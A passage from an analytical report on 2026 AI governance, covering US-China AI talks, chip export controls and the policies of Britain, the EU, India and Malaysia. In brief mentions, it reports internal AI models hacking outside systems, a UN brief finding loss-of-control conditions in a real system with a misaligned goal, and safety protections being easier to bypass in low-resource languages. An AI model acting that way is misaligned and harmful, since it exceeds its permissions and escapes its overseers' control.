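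US domestic policy became less hands-off than this language suggests. The Center for American Progress describes a "secret, de facto licensing system" for frontier models, which grew out of a voluntary framework that Trump ordered on June 2, 2026. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6 under the new approach. The framework exempted Chinese open-weight models, so for a time Washington restricted American models more than Chinese ones.

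On September 29, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The accord contains no commitment to China. It could still help the talks because Beijing has demanded proof that American rules bind American companies, though a voluntary accord is weaker proof than a law would be.

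In Washington, Trump had said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to Mills. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' copy of the Bessent story. In Shenzhen, he told the assembled leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) both contrast this with Xi's call for cooperation on safety.

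Trump treats regulation differently from an understanding with Xi, which is how he could reject regulation and agree on guardrails on the same day. A multilateral rule would give other countries a say over American companies, and Washington could not easily change it. An understanding with Xi binds no company directly, needs no vote in Congress and lasts only as long as both presidents want it to. Trump's hostility to global rules is therefore poor evidence that he would refuse a deal with Beijing. It may still limit what the deal can contain, because restricting American developers would require the kind of domestic law he opposes.

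China, by contrast, prefers a wider setting. The Yuyuan Tantian post calls for the talks to become part of a broader framework in which more countries have a voice. For now Beijing has accepted two-way talks, which give it the equal treatment it has long asked for from Washington.

### Why export controls stayed outside the agreements

Greer said chip controls were not on the agenda in September, according to Huxiu, and none of the published AI agreements mentions them. The two countries did bargain over them in 2025, when Washington traded H20 licences for rare-earth magnets. Export controls are therefore negotiable in principle, but the governments have dealt with them in trade talks rather than in the AI agreements.

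Keeping chip controls out of AI agreements leaves the US free to tighten them. It filed the November rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting without breaking any promise on AI. If a deal had mentioned chips, Beijing could have treated each new control as a breach. In the same interview in which he praised the military agreement, Bessent said that the US had "curtailed" remote access and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

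China's reasons are less obvious, because it has complained about the controls since at least the Geneva talks. One is that it now wants relief from them less than it did. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chips, although Beijing had held back many of the purchases. Another is that China could get a hotline without giving anything up, and probably wouldn't have got one if it had insisted on chips first.

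Both governments seem willing to handle their disputes separately. On September 8, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and 12 days later the two sides were discussing AI in New York. This approach works for an incident channel, which doesn't reduce either side's capabilities. Agreeing to slow development would be much harder while one side was still restricting the other's access to chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new curbs and the unfinished tariff deal could strain even the present truce.

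### Did the narrowing gap bring the talks about?

The timing of US-China talks on AI counts against the explanation that the 2026 talks happened because Chinese models were catching up. According to this explanation, once Kimi K3 came within months of the best American models in July, Washington could no longer hope to make AI safe by controlling only its own companies. But the two countries had planned their autumn talks after the May summit, two months before K3. The earlier timing doesn't fit either. The countries met in Geneva in 2024, when Chinese models were about seven months behind on average, and there is no record of formal AI talks in 2025, even though DeepSeek's R1 was only about a month behind at the start of that year.

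The US government responded directly to K3 by accusing Moonshot of evading controls and investigating rented chips. Bessent still says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. K3 may have given the US more reason to want Chinese developers in any safety arrangement, but its clearest effect was to strengthen US efforts to widen the gap.

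Fear of accidents explains the content of the talks better. In April, Mythos Preview showed how well AI could hack. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside systems, and both paused some training, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank also cites a Reuters report that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had floated having companies in both countries "police themselves". The two governments then agreed on a channel for incidents, as one would expect if incidents worried them.

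The near miss involving the cargo ship may have added to the concern, though neither government has linked it to the New York talks. Huxiu notes that CNN published the story two days before the talks. The story can't have prompted them, since officials had already scheduled them, but the Americans had known about the near miss for months.

Fear is a less convincing explanation for the pace of the talks, because two governments that were seriously afraid of runaway agents could have named a contact office within a week. Trump has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

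The trade talks explain that pace and the choice of negotiators. Bessent and He already met regularly, and the presidents needed results to announce at each summit. A dialogue on AI was easy to offer and appeared on the Chinese list beside tariff cuts and the loan of two giant pandas. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in Shenzhen that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might start with something easy to build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But trade does not explain why the two sides chose AI incidents in particular, since they could have added other items to the list instead.

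Summit diplomacy most plausibly determined when the US and China reached agreements on AI, and recent accidents determined what those agreements covered. The capability gap mainly affected what they left out. The agreements cover hotlines, testing methods and military decisions, none of which would change which country leads in AI. They omit chips and the pace of development, where a concession could change who leads.

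Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. If the AI dialogue continued after the truce lapsed, that would be good evidence that both governments value the dialogue for its own sake. If Beijing suspended it in response to a new chip rule or tariff, that would suggest Beijing sees the dialogue more as leverage.

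## Britain, the European Union, India and Malaysia

Britain, the European Union, India and Malaysia all have less AI computing power than China, yet they want quite different things from AI governance. This suggests that trailing in AI does not by itself make governments want rules for the leader. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's figures showing that the US has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent. Everyone else shares the remaining 10 percent.

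### Compute and developers

| | AI computing | Best-known developer |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,400 chips | Google DeepMind, which Google owns |
| European Union | JUPITER, a public supercomputer with about 24,000 chips | Mistral |
| India | A subsidised national pool of about 38,000 chips | Sarvam AI |
| Malaysia | Private data centres in Johor with contracts for more than 2,300 megawatts | YTL AI Labs |

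The first three figures leave out private data centres, so each understates the true total. Together they come to about 67,000 chips, fewer than the 81,000 H100 equivalents that Cottier and Bye estimated for a single Chinese site at Horinger. The data centre capacity contracted in Johor would power more than a million modern Nvidia chips if operators built all of it for AI, but most of it serves foreign companies.

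Government spending on AI is small by American standards. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund for British AI companies (Kendall, 2026). That is less than 1 percent of what Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. The EU announced a larger sum in February 2025, €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all the chips were Nvidia B300s, their combined computing power would equal that of 1.25 million H100s, a little under half of what Chinese companies can already use.

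### Britain: influence through testing

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023 and set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) the same year. But in February 2025 it joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which about 60 countries signed, including France, China and India. The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. The summit itself had moved away from safety rules, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* found that interest in significant regulation seemed to have declined.

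AISI gives Britain more influence than its compute would suggest. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model and confirmed that it could find unknown security flaws, and in July it and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that AISI gives Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". But AISI relies on American companies to let it test their closed models before release.

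Kendall said in April that pausing AI would be a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. The tone had changed by November, when Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, read a parliamentary committee a letter from AISI warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He added that Britain's cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

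Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

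None of these restricts compute or the pace of development. The third resembles Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, and Burnham told the committee that the experts might work inside the AI companies.

The plan faces opposition in Washington. A White House official said in September that the US would press G20 members not to create AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). Later that month Burnham offered Britain to the UN General Assembly as an "honest broker" for global standards, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the support of both the US and China. The first three guardrails could work through existing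 testing institutes, which might make them easier for Washington to accept. The fourth is awkward for China, because a developer that releases open weights cannot control who uses them.

### The European Union: binding law, partly postponed

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

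That threshold shows how hard it is to regulate by compute. DeepSeek's V3 came close to the best American models of its day, yet its training used about a third of the operations the threshold sets. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below it, but then has to make the case for doing so itself.

The EU has since delayed other parts of the law. In July 2025 the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and other European companies asked for a two-year pause. Tanner and colleagues report that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, later postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months. The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards were not ready.

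The delay mostly helps companies that use AI or build products with it, many of them European. It left in place the duties on the most capable models, which fall mainly on American companies. A region with little frontier industry burdens fewer of its own companies by regulating frontier developers than by regulating manufacturers and banks, so being behind may have made these duties easier to keep. Being behind does not explain why the EU wrote a law at all, since India and Malaysia are also behind and could have done the same.

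### India: access first

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi from February 16 to 20, 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift in focus from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The summit's declaration has seven pillars, including "democratising" AI resources, economic growth and skills (*AI Impact Summit 2026*, Bhavsar, 2026). One of the seven concerns secure and trusted AI.

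Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, signed. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, gives a total of 91, perhaps because others signed later. The US, China, Britain and Russia all signed, which was easier because the text contained no concrete commitments. Fortune (2026) reports that many participants had hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI, and that some of them left with mixed feelings.

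India's emphasis on access fits its position. Sarvam AI's largest model at the time of the summit had 105 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, so India has more to gain in the near term from cheap chips and models than from restraining foreign companies. India also has a long record of rejecting rules that lock in a hierarchy among countries, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

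India's language about equal access resembles China's, but India has not taken China's side. During the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals. India wants access to American chips, and joining the American supply chain is probably more useful for that than criticising it. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined the partnership in June, when it reached 24 signatories.

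### Malaysia: rules for chips

Malaysia's main AI policy problem is keeping its data-centre business while the US and China argue over who may use the chips. In early 2025 its trade minister said the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. That July, days after reports that the US was planning to restrict chip sales to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, tranship or transit advanced American AI chips. Companies must give at least 30 days' notice. In a trade agreement that October, Malaysia also promised to cooperate with American export controls.

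The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stay in Johor. Such rentals were legal under American law at the time and brought Malaysia much of its business, so Malaysia accepted the part of American policy that harmed it least. The US rule of November 2026 removed that option by restricting the rentals.

Malaysia has more reason than most countries to want international rules on who may use chips, since American decisions can empty its data centres. But its next shipment of chips also depends on those decisions, and campaigning publicly against US export controls could make that shipment less likely.

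### The UN panel and the global dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the US demanded a vote. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the US and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's summary of the meeting. The US called the panel a "significant overreach". Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia, Newsday reported.

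| | Paris declaration, February 2025 | Appointment of UN panel, February 2026 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused | Against | Signed |
| Britain | Refused | In favour | Signed |
| European Union | Signed | Backed it | Signed |
| India | Signed | Backed it through the G77 | Signed |
| China | Signed | In favour | Signed |

The G77, a bloc of developing countries that includes India and Malaysia, regretted that the US had forced a vote. Britain refused to sign the Paris text for being vague and then signed an equally vague one in New Delhi, matching the US both times. Between those two decisions, it voted against the US on the panel. Britain evidently follows the US on some declarations, but not on a body that supplies evidence about risk.

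The panel has worked quickly. Its preliminary report, published on July 1, warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its September brief on the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concludes that all three conditions for losing control were present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. A November brief on helping countries build AI skills found that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data (UN Innovation Network, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). The first full report is due in 2027. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

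The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has produced less. Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, and the co-chairs later published a summary (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

More than 1,500 organisations, governments and others sent written submissions during the preparations for Geneva. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Since most governments are far behind in AI, this suggests that being behind leads them to seek access more reliably than limits.

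### What separates governments that are equally far behind

None of the four has a domestically owned frontier developer. Britain comes closest with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. Distance from the frontier therefore cannot explain much of the difference between the four. Legal tradition explains the form of their policies. The EU already regulated product safety and personal data through binding law across its whole market, and it took a similar approach to AI. Britain usually leaves new technology to existing regulators and expert bodies, which is consistent with having an institute that tests models but cannot ban them.

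Domestic industry explains more of what each one asks for. Malaysia earns money from chips, so its rules are about chips. India has a large technology workforce but few frontier models of its own, so it wants cheap access to other countries' models. The EU kept its rules for frontier models but postponed those that would have burdened its own companies.

Reliance on the US seems to limit only loosely what governments will say against it. Britain and most EU members depend on American security guarantees as well as American chips, but they still supported the UN panel. Malaysia has no such guarantee, yet it has done the most to accommodate American chip policy, presumably because the US can easily hurt its data-centre industry.

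Britain's change of tone during 2026 is also hard to attribute to the gap, because the country was about as far behind in November as in April. By November there was more evidence of danger, including the summer's incidents and the attacks on British institutions, and Britain had a new prime minister.

### Could middle powers act together?

In June, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, less than two weeks after the company extended access to institutions in 15 partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a warning about dependence. It argues that the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. If progress is fast and the premium is large, the US has the motive and the power to ration access.

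The gap between American and Chinese models therefore matters to third countries too. A government that lost access to American models could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind in early December. If American controls widened that lag to nine months, losing American access would set the government back three times as far. Controls aimed at China would then also increase American leverage over allies. However, switching would only partly reduce a government's dependence on the United States, because much of the world runs Chinese models on American chips. Bresnick notes that at least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

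Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the US or China alone, but that together they can preserve some independence. In theory, they have enough compute to try. The 10 percent of supercomputing power outside the US and China is two-thirds of China's share, and AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely 1 percent. But American companies own some of that 10 percent, and the rest is split among many owners with their own plans for it.

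Kendall proposed a more modest approach in which countries share their methods for testing models and invest jointly where they already have strengths. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that countries find a chokepoint in the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML. That gives a government something to bargain with, though the US can retaliate. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the Netherlands relies on the US for its defence.

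Critics doubt that any of this amounts to leverage. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra argues that combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American frontier models, as one proposal suggests, would only deepen Europe's dependence. Her objection is strong where a European company would hand over its data and could not easily change supplier, but weaker for testing, because AISI can examine an American model without making British industry depend on it.

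Middle powers probably have enough leverage to bargain for access, but not enough to make the US accept limits on its developers. The EU comes closest, because it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. A developer can respond by keeping its newest model out of Europe, and much of the harm would fall on European users unless a European company makes an equally good one.
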